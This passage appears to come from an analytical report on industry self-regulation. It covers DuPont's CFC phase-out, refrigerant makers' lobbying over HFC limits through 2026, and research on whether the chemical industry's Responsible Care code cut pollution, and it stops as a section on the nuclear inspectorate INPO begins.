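DuPont's bet paid off only in part, because many customers found they could do without chemicals resembling CFCs. European spray makers at first hoped for a chemical they could use in their existing equipment. When Johnson Wax and others began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, the rest of the industry switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs.

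Electronics firms used a different CFC to clean circuit boards and had insisted for years that they couldn't replace it. But the solvent was a tiny part of the value of their products, and they had no close ties to the chemical companies. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could replace it, and other firms redesigned their production so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Maxwell and Briscoe call solvent sales the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

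Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement for CFCs. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, and when they did switch, most chose HCFCs and HFCs. But the chemical companies lost part of this market. Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household market. This hurt Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC maker, which had planned to sell HFCs.

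By 1993, forecasts of how much CFC use HCFCs and HFCs would replace had fallen from 39% to 26%. Congress also taxed the extra profit that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. Falkner concludes that the industry never found a solution in which everybody won, and that the treaty was only second best for companies that had fought regulation for more than ten years. DuPont therefore took a real risk in accepting the end of CFCs, even though it expected to benefit.

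### Slower deadlines and sales abroad

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs only as far as its substitutes allowed. When governments met in London in June 1990 to tighten the treaty, the European Community proposed to end CFCs by 1997. Hoechst, which earned only about 0.5% of its turnover from them, had already set a target of 1995. DuPont doubted that CFCs could be completely phased out by 1997, and the United States and Japan held out for 2000, which became the deadline.

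The company was more determined to protect HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, but still do some. HFCs contain no chlorine and spare the ozone layer, though they warm the climate and governments later restricted them too. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and in January 1990 Bedsole urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them. Congress limited them anyway. In 1992 lobbying by American companies helped win permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030. The moral case for protecting the ozone layer was the same for both chemicals, but DuPont was leaving the CFC business and entering the HCFC business.

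Once substitutes were nearly ready, DuPont wanted CFCs phased out sooner. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to bring the deadline forward, and President George H. W. Bush then announced that American production would end by the end of 1995. DuPont planned to stop in 1994, but car makers protested that 140 million cars on American roads still had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and the government had to ask DuPont to continue for another year.

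These dates applied to rich countries. In a full-page advertisement in April 1992, which Greenpeace quotes, DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in the "US and other developed countries." The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years and let producers in rich countries exceed their own limits by up to 15% to supply them. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, roughly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, while American consumption fell to zero. China made large quantities itself, so these figures don't show how much DuPont sold there. But any such sales were legal, and DuPont's promise didn't cover them.

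### Countries outside the treaty

A country that refused to sign the treaty could have kept making cheap CFCs and attracted the factories that used them. To prevent this, the original trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members by January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export CFCs to non-members, and rich countries had to count any such exports as their own consumption. Later amendments banned all CFC exports to non-members.

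Members also agreed to list goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and to stop importing them from non-members. They would then consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards. Countries that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it could be exempt even if they hadn't signed, so the penalty was for refusing to cut back.

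South Korea shows how this worked. It was close to making all the CFCs it needed, with domestic production rising from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics a year, and a ban on goods made with CFCs could have shut it out of its main markets, the United States and Europe. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. A year later, experts advised that detecting the traces CFCs left on such goods would cost far more than it was worth, and members never imposed the ban. The threat apparently still helped persuade South Korea to join, although the country also stood to gain extra time and technical help.

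Trade threats weren't enough to bring in India and China, which had almost 40% of the world's population and huge home markets. They made their membership conditional on money. In 1990 members set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. The OECD notes that the trade rules grew stronger with each new member, because non-members had fewer countries to trade with. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol.

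### The six conditions

American producers went through two rounds of restriction, which makes it possible to compare the conditions while the firms stay the same.

| Condition | US spray ban, 1975–78 | Worldwide phase-out, from 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | Strong: federal agencies and a dozen states were considering limits | Strong: the EPA was discussing an 85% cut |
| Shared reputation | Moderate: the public turned against CFC sprays of every brand | Weak: DuPont wanted the credit for itself |
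| Profitable substitute | Strong for spray makers, absent for DuPont | Strong for large producers, though they still had to develop it |
| Coverage | Weak: European producers kept selling | Strong, but ten years later in developing countries |
| Verification | Strong: only five American companies made CFCs in bulk | Moderate: few large producers, but late reports and smuggling |
| Sanctions | Strong once the ban took effect | Strong for outsiders, weaker for members |

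DuPont faced a serious threat of regulation in both periods, yet it resisted in the first and cooperated in the second. The threat may have been necessary for its cooperation, but it wasn't enough by itself. The largest differences between the periods were whether DuPont had a profitable substitute and how widely the rule would apply. These were linked because the substitute could earn a profit only if the rule covered almost everyone. We can't use one company's history to separate the effects of these two differences from those of everything else that changed, including the science and DuPont's experience of losing the first fight.

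Shared reputation seems to have mattered least in 1988. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued for announcing the phase-out quickly because another producer might do it first and take the credit. DuPont was trying to stand apart from its industry and wasn't worried about how its rivals' conduct would affect it.

Governments could watch a handful of large producers fairly easily, but not every shipment. By August 1997 only 113 of 161 countries had reported their figures for 1995. Smuggling had become a serious problem, partly because traders could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits did not cover. Members agreed in 1997 to license all imports and exports, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up a licensing system.

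DuPont risked only embarrassment if it broke its promise to leave the CFC business by the turn of the century, yet it planned to finish about six years early. By then it had substitutes to sell, and every extra year of cheap CFCs would have delayed its customers' switch to them.

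## Why did refrigerant makers ask for limits on HFCs?

The chemicals that DuPont and its rivals sold in place of CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These spare the ozone layer, but pound for pound they can warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs Despite Promise of Lower Prices*. Unlike the CFC makers of the 1970s, much of the American industry that made HFCs, or equipment that ran on them, lobbied for limits. In 2026 its trade groups sued the government for loosening those limits.

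### The phase-down and its allowances

In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) credit a 2009 paper by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders and his team with persuading governments to act on HFCs. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the ozone treaty even though the aim was to protect the climate. The amendment phases HFCs down, so some production will continue.

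The United States enacted its own HFC phase-down in the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020. The act requires an 85% cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds U.S. EPA's HFC Cap-and-Trade Program Under AIM Act*. The cap is now 60% of a historical baseline and will fall to 30% in 2029, according to *Not Cool* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

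Companies need tradable allowances from the EPA to make or import HFCs. The EPA bases each company's allowances on the average of its three highest years between 2011 and 2019 (Clark, 2024, *DC Circuit skeptical of challenge to EPA effort to curb emissions*). This favors established companies, because one whose sales peaked in 2012 still gets credit for that year, while one that started in 2020 has no record. Importers challenged the formula in court and lost, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place in June 2026 (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

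A cap like this can protect the profits of the companies it restricts, because newcomers can't freely add to the supply. A producer that sells 60% of its former volume keeps the same revenue if the price rises by two-thirds. At 15% of its former volume, the price would have to be nearly seven times as high, and many customers would switch to something else long before that. Higher prices might make up for the early cuts, but an HFC maker needs another product to profit from the later ones.

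### Who asked for the limits

Two trade groups led the lobbying. The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI) represents more than 300 equipment makers. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy represents both chemical producers and equipment makers, and it once fought limits on CFCs under another name.

In public, the two groups argued that ratifying Kigali would help American jobs and trade. In 2018 they published a forecast that it would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs, add $5 billion a year to exports and cut imports by nearly $7 billion. The groups wanted the amendment ratified, so the figures are better evidence of what they hoped to gain than of what would happen. The president of Lennox International, which makes air conditioners and refrigeration equipment, testified for the Alliance at a U.S. House hearing. When the Senate approved Kigali in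 September 2022, AHRI took credit for the vote.

The equipment makers also wanted rules about their own products. A cap on HFCs restricts the supply but doesn't stop anyone from selling a new freezer that needs them. According to its comments on the EPA's proposal, AHRI therefore petitioned the EPA to set limits and deadlines for each type of new equipment, after working with nearly a hundred other interested parties. With a common deadline, a manufacturer that redesigns its products doesn't lose customers to one that keeps selling the old design.

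Pre-emption doesn't explain this lobbying well. The EPA had tried to restrict HFCs under an earlier program, but a federal appeals court ruled against it. A company that mainly feared regulation should have welcomed that decision. Instead Chemours, which sold HFCs and had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in an attempt to restore the restrictions (ACHR News, *Chemours to petition Supreme Court on SNAP 20 rule regulating HFCs*, 2018). Companies may still have worried about state regulation, since some states wanted their own limits and a single national rule would be easier to follow than many different ones.

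### Patented replacements and cheap ones

Chemours had a replacement to sell: hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), fluorinated chemicals that break down quickly in the air and so warm the climate far less than HFCs. DuPont and its American rival Honeywell developed the HFO that car makers adopted for air conditioning, and held important patents on it. Chemours inherited DuPont's share of the business, and Honeywell later spun off its own as Solstice Advanced Materials. In its appeal, Chemours argued that American companies had invested "well over a billion dollars" in HFOs and similar alternatives, according to Refindustry's *Chemours files appeal concerning SNAP 20 rule to regulate HFCs*.

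HFOs therefore repeat the pattern of DuPont's CFC substitutes. But hydrocarbons such as propane and isobutane could also replace HFCs, and Greenpeace had promoted them as refrigerants since the early 1990s. They are cheap, nobody holds a patent on the chemicals themselves, and they had already taken most of the German household refrigerator market from HFCs. Established German appliance makers at first warned that refrigerators using these flammable chemicals were dangerous, then began making them too.

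If chemical companies supported limits on HFCs only because they expected to sell HFOs as the replacement, they should have worried about hydrocarbons, which customers could buy instead. The companies also knew how many customers they had lost in the CFC phase-out. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had gone to fluorinated replacements. In the rest, users had found other technologies, contained their leaks or done without.

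Their support for limits was therefore a gamble on the uses where hydrocarbons are hardest to adopt. Hydrocarbons are flammable, which matters less in a kitchen refrigerator, which holds very little refrigerant, than in a large system with long pipes. When three associations of distributors and contractors sued the EPA in 2026, one of them warned of "a rushed transition to highly flammable A3 refrigerants," the safety class that includes propane (PHCC 2026). This is weak evidence of an attempt to protect HFOs, since contractors don't own the patents and would have to handle the flammable gas.

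The patent explanation also fails for many equipment makers. HillPhoenix, which makes refrigeration systems for supermarkets, supports limits on HFCs and sells systems that run on carbon dioxide. Nobody can patent carbon dioxide, but companies like HillPhoenix can profit from the equipment that uses it, whether or not a chemical company earns anything from the refrigerant.

### The rules change

In October 2023 the EPA set the equipment limits that AHRI and others had asked for. The limits cap a refrigerant's global warming potential, which is the warming it causes relative to the same weight of carbon dioxide. New supermarket systems, for example, would have to use refrigerants with a potential below 150 or 300, depending on the system.

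Even supporters objected to some of the details. AHRI, the Alliance, Chemours and the equipment maker Trane all asked the EPA to reconsider parts of the rule, and Chemours also sued, according to EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration and Judicial Review*. According to the agency's reply (EPA, 2024), Chemours complained that one provision would delay the rule and treat American and foreign manufacturing differently.

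Supermarkets had stronger objections, because they would have to buy the new equipment. The NRDC names Kroger and Piggly Wiggly as leaders of a minority of chains that fought the limits. In March 2025 the EPA, now under the second Trump administration, announced that it would reconsider the rule because, it said, the rule raised the cost of food and semiconductors. The final version, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), came out in May 2026 and raised the limit for new supermarket systems to 1,400 until 2032, when the stricter limits return. It also set a limit of 700 for cold-storage warehouses until 2032 and delayed compliance for some chip-making equipment until 2030.

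The EPA estimated that the changes would save equipment owners $976 million by 2050. It listed losses to manufacturers among the costs but did not estimate their size. It did not change the supply cap, because the AIM Act sets its schedule. Supermarkets can therefore install more equipment that needs HFCs while the supply shrinks. The EPA projects that this will make refrigerant prices 12 to 24% higher by 2029.

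### Does money already spent keep support alive?

Manufacturers had spent heavily to meet the old deadlines. HillPhoenix had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia, according to *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026). Lennox told the EPA that it had spent millions of dollars on raw materials and that a delay would lead customers to cancel orders. John Hurst, the Alliance's director, called the investment "a sunk cost," meaning money that a company can't get back.

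Sunk costs can change which law a firm wants, even though economists usually advise firms to ignore them. Suppose a manufacturer earns 80 from its old product. If a law made customers switch, the manufacturer could earn 110 from a new product, but converting its factory would cost 50. Before the conversion, it opposes the law, which would leave it with only 60. After the conversion, it earns 110 if the law stays and at most 80 if the law is repealed, even if it can restart the old production line, so it now has reason to defend the law.

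In June 2026 AHRI and the Alliance sued to restore the supermarket deadlines. Hurst complained that the delay was "rewarding the companies that did not invest," meaning foreign manufacturers that could keep selling their old equipment in the United States. The filings collected in the Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* show that other companies and trade groups took different sides.

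| Who | Business | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AHRI and the Alliance | Make equipment and refrigerants | Sued to undo the delay for supermarkets |
| Three distributor and contractor associations | Sell, install and repair equipment | Sued to undo the delays for supermarkets and cold storage |
| Four associations whose members rely on refrigeration | Buy and use equipment | Asked to defend the new rule in court |
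| Alta Refrigeration | Makes and installs industrial systems | Asked to defend the new rule, but also sued over its cold-storage limits |

*The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that Alta, which also makes refrigeration equipment, thinks the EPA didn't loosen the limits enough. So belonging to the industry did not by itself lead a company to defend the old rule.

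AHRI and the Alliance had wanted limits before their members finished converting their factories, so the dispute can't show how much the spending on conversion influenced them. The distributors and contractors provide a better test because some deadlines suited them and one didn't. They were ready for the commercial refrigeration deadlines and opposed delaying them, but they welcomed another part of the same rule, which let them install air conditioners made or imported before 2025. Without that change, distributors could have been left with worthless stock that nobody was allowed to install.

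Chemical producers could also gain from the delay, since higher HFC prices make their allowances more valuable. The Alliance opposed the delay anyway, which suggests that its members expected to lose more on new products than they would gain on old ones. But a trade group's members don't always agree, even when the group takes a single position, and at least one producer, Solstice, was willing to compromise. It asked the EPA to preserve the requirements "as much as possible" and suggested shorter extensions.

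According to the NRDC, the EPA told the manufacturers they were free to sell their newer products voluntarily, but acknowledged that makers of older equipment would undercut them. DuPont had faced the same problem with its CFC substitutes.

The manufacturers' spending kept them supporting the rule, but it did not stop a government that wanted to help their customers from loosening it. The EPA proposed changing the supermarkets' deadlines before they took effect. By contrast, AHRI and the Alliance said in May 2026 that more than 90% of new home and light commercial equipment already used the newer refrigerants (reprinted as HPAC's *AHRI*, 2026). The EPA did not raise the limits for newly made home air conditioners, perhaps because the switch was almost complete, or because home buyers lack the supermarkets' lobbying power.

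In August, AHRI and the Alliance asked the appeals court to speed up their case, on a schedule that could bring a ruling as early as 2027, according to *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (Cheuk, 2026). President Trump, who signed the AIM Act in his first term, has said he wants to get rid of it. Repeal would also end the supply cap, but it would require an act of Congress. Manufacturers have an advantage in Congress that they lacked at the EPA, because their factories are spread across the country. Chemnick attributes the AIM Act's support from both parties partly to this.

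## Did Responsible Care make chemical firms pollute less?

The companies that asked for limits on HFCs had newer products to sell, but most chemical makers in the 1980s did not. They faced public distrust of the whole industry and responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that trade associations required their members to adopt. The code restricted how firms ran their plants and raised their costs far more than it limited their sales. It did not cap production or require any company to withdraw a product. Responsible Care is therefore a milder self-limiting standard than the CFC phase-out, but researchers can check what it achieved using federal records of toxic emissions.

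### Bhopal and the Canadian code

On December 3, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injuring many thousands more. Barnett and King call it the deadliest industrial accident on record. Insurers became warier of anything involving chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had already drafted a code in 1979, a one-page statement of good intentions. A dozen companies signed it in 1983. Others refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged Dow by their opinion of chemical companies in general, so its own good record did little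 for it. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the program to this realization.

Bhopal and a discouraging opinion poll ended the hesitation, and in 1984 the association made signing a condition of membership. Its leaders also hoped to pre-empt regulation. They had seen rules increase in the United States, and the Canadian government was reviewing its law on contaminants.

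The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Its members ratified the program in October 1989, and companies had to take part to stay in the association. The industry needed a better public reputation, as the share of Americans who viewed it favorably fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

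### What members had to do

The American program consisted of ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport and customers' use of the products. They specified what companies had to organize but set no targets for results. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

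Compliance still cost money. The Canadian association raised its dues significantly to pay for the program, and companies had to train staff, collect data and consult people living near their plants. Some Canadian firms also grudgingly accepted that they would lose sales to customers who didn't meet the program's standards.

The American association had little way of knowing which members complied. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members at first had no deadline, and that only the consultant who added up the figures knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place. It also began telling one of its committees which companies were behind, so that board members and staff could urge them to catch up.

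From 1994 a member company could ask for an outside review, and about half had done so by July 2000. The review team included managers from other chemical companies. The team checked, for example, that a company had a plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company could keep the team's report to itself.

The association said it had never expelled a member, though some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, but a trade association also depends on its members' dues and can't afford to drive many of them away.

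The association of chemical distributors, the companies that resell and deliver chemicals, did expel members that refused outside checks. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, because the manufacturers that supplied them were already auditing them individually, and a single shared audit was less trouble.

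### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report their emissions each year. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that require emergency action after smaller spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit that year, given its size and branch of the industry. Each plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions. A firm's score was the average for its plants,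 with larger plants counting for more.

Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they had worse scores, were larger, operated in dirtier branches of the industry, or had names or brands that business students recognized. Members' scores then improved more slowly than those of non-members. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly 50% over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted the attention of activists and others to non-members.

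The evidence that members did no better than other firms is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can estimate the program's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would overstate their pollution relative to other firms.

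### Separating the program from the firms that joined it

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is hard to interpret. If firms joined because they found it difficult to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly even without the program, and it would look less effective than it was. It would look more effective than it was if the firms that joined were already planning to clean up.

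Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, deal with this by looking for reasons to join that are unrelated to the plant they are studying. When a company joins, all its plants become members. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, because it already has to do part of the work. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Any effect on pollution in Louisiana should then come from the program. Economists call a factor like the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable.

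This approach can't be used for companies with only one plant, because it requires others for comparison. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of membership, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

The Dow example also shows where the method could go wrong. If Dow's engineers developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would have reduced pollution in Louisiana independently of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that such transfers are small. Their statistical tests gave no sign of a problem, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

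Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so a member's plant could still get cleaner over time, but nearly four years later than it otherwise would have. Growth in members' output probably doesn't explain the increase, because pollution intensity, which adjusts for the scale of a plant's operations, also rose by 15.1%.

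### Why a pollution code attracted polluters

Dirtier firms had more to gain by joining. Suppose that pressure from activists and inspectors costs a dirty firm 10 a year and a clean firm 2, that membership halves this cost, and that dues and paperwork cost 3 a year. The dirty firm gains 2 by joining, and the clean firm loses 2. Economists call this adverse selection. An audit could keep the dirty firm from joining without cleaning up, but if the cleanup cost it another 4 a year, it would also lose 2 by joining, and the program would have no members.

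Real companies had other reasons to join. A large, well-known company suffers so much from the industry's bad reputation that improving that reputation may be worthwhile even if smaller firms free-ride. This fits King and Lenox's finding that large and well-known firms joined more often.

After joining, a firm could also do less than it had promised without anyone noticing, a problem known as moral hazard. Membership brought it some credit for good conduct and reduced some of the pressure that had made pollution control worth paying for. Anyone could look up the firm's emissions in the federal database, but the code set no numerical target to compare them with. High emissions might mean that the firm was ignoring the code, or that it was complying at a slow pace it had chosen.

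Emissions data from the American program are evidence against the view that firms will follow a code without penalties if they meet often enough and learn from one another. The program was a good test of that view because the association held thousands of meetings and other forums, where executives could compare progress and embarrass the laggards.

Peer pressure may have worked better in other areas. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized member companies. Some said the program had changed little beyond their paperwork, while managers at others called it a "whole new way of thinking." But all 16 had begun to audit the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short, so a company that broke the rules could lose business.

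### What outside auditors changed

Government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to an estimate that Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado cite. By 2002, then, the law required most of what a company did to follow the program's codes.

The association redesigned the program that year. Its vice president for Responsible Care, Terry Yosie, said the association was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor and had to renew it every three years. The first audits were due by the end of 2007.

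Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether compulsory certification reduced emissions. They compared the change in members' emissions after the requirement began with the change at other chemical plants, so that a new law or a recession affecting both groups equally would cancel out. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents.

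A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and tracking progress toward them, but the program still set no limits on pollution. About half the members had also been through the earlier, optional reviews, which may have left less for the new auditors to find.

The original program may have done more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification became compulsory. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li and Khanna) lists it among the studies finding that self-regulation can improve participants' performance. If the program did do more about accidents, that would make sense, because an explosion gets into the news at once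 and damages other companies' reputations, whereas routine emissions appear in a database that few people read.

### Protection for everyone's share price

Barnett and King measured how much one company's accident hurt other companies' share prices. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each one, they calculated how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations were from their expected value five days later.

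Before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical firm cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. Once the program began, the loss became negligible. Memories of Bhopal were fading by then, but Barnett and King found that the time since the disaster didn't explain the change.

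After Responsible Care began, accidents at member companies did less damage to other firms' share prices, and non-members benefited as much as members did. A company could therefore get the same protection without joining or paying anything.

Barnett and King think communication is the most likely explanation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, worked with local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies, while the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. We can't tell from share prices what reassured investors, and other changes around 1990 may have contributed. But the finding fits the emissions studies. The companies needed to repair their reputation, and they found a way that didn't require cutting pollution any faster.

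It is less clear why members kept paying for a benefit that outsiders got free. They did so perhaps partly because a company couldn't drop the code without leaving the trade association, which had offered lobbying, public relations and technical advice long before the program existed. Reluctant members could also put off most of what the code required.

### The industry's case

The industry points to its falling emissions. In Canada, association members cut their total emissions, not counting carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues caution that legal limits, government reporting rules and other voluntary programs account for part of the drop. One of the largest cuts, 94%, was in CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol was phasing out anyway. But members and outsiders told Moffet and colleagues that Responsible Care had helped get every company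 to improve, instead of just a few leaders.

The Canadian program was also stricter than the early American one. Since 1994 it has required verification by outside teams that include local residents, and it asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach. No study has compared its members with similar Canadian firms outside the program, as King and Lenox did for the United States, so its effect on pollution remains uncertain.

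Members also report commercial benefits, including faster permits, cheaper insurance and, in at least one case, a lower interest rate from a bank. If these gains are large, the program was less of a sacrifice than its costs suggest.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Since 2017, it reports, members have cut greenhouse gas emissions relative to output by 14% and hazardous air pollutants by 6%. The 2024 edition reported a 2% increase in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 14% rise in the number of facilities reporting them. Neither edition compares members with other companies, so the figures can't show how much of any change the program caused.

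Critics doubt that Responsible Care was ever mainly meant to cut pollution. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the consumer advocacy group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, argues that the association started the program to deflect criticism. The Canadian association has cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members, and it lobbied against some of the stronger powers proposed for Canada's main environmental law. But wanting to avoid regulation doesn't make a code useless, because if firms act in response to the threat of law, even a strict code would start as an attempt to avoid regulation.

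### The six conditions

| Condition | American program before 2002 | After compulsory certification |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | Strong: the industry expected tougher rules after Bhopal | Weaker: the law already required most of what the codes asked |
| Shared reputation | Strong at adoption: accidents lowered rivals' share prices, though hardly at all once the program began | Unknown: the share-price data end in 2000 |
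| Profitable substitute | Weak: some savings on waste, but no new product to sell | Weak |
| Coverage | Moderate: most of the industry's output, but few of its firms | Moderate |
| Verification | Weak: self-assessment and optional reviews | Moderate: independent audits, but of management systems |
| Sanctions | Weak: no expulsions | Uncertain: reports of discipline, but little detail |

The threat of legislation and a shared reputation were enough to get companies to adopt Responsible Care. But without a profitable substitute to sell, a member had no commercial reason to do more than the codes required. DuPont finished leaving the CFC business early because it wanted its customers to switch to its new products, whereas a chemical company that cut its emissions ahead of schedule usually just spent more.

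Gaps in coverage probably did less harm to Responsible Care's members than to American CFC makers in the 1970s. The members accounted for about 80% of the industry's production in 2002, and the codes barely limited their sales, so outsiders had little business to pick up. The weak limits also help explain how the program has lasted for more than 35 years with so few penalties, so its survival is poor evidence that firms will keep to a costly standard when nobody punishes them for breaking it.

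Weak verification and sanctions fit the poor results before 2002, but they can't be the whole explanation, because compulsory audits brought no measurable improvement. Responsible Care never set a limit on pollution, so auditors couldn't hold companies to one.

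## How did nuclear operators get each other to obey a private standard?

In 1979, five years before Bhopal, the accident at Three Mile Island led the companies that owned America's other nuclear plants to set up a private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Like Responsible Care, INPO is funded by its members and restricts how they run their plants, not how much they sell. But INPO inspects every plant, and a bad result can raise a company's insurance premiums and contribute to its managers losing their jobs.

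### Why one accident threatened every plant

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended stricter government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." The utilities founded INPO in December, two months after the commission's report. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) recounts this history and considers INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

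Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself," officials told Joseph Rees for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The accident showed the utilities that the public and the government would judge them all by the worst plant. "We sink or swim together," one nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010). Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident bore this out, as the country shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

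Plant owners sometimes protected their shared reputation in ways that didn't make plants safer. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle.

The utilities were also liable for one another's accidents. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible company's insurance. The commentator Jack Devanney argues that this shared liability led them to create INPO. But the law was older than the Three Mile Island accident, so liability alone had not been enough to make them act.

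The wish to pre-empt regulation explains less here than it did for the chemical industry, because the utilities already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and could not expect INPO to replace it.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

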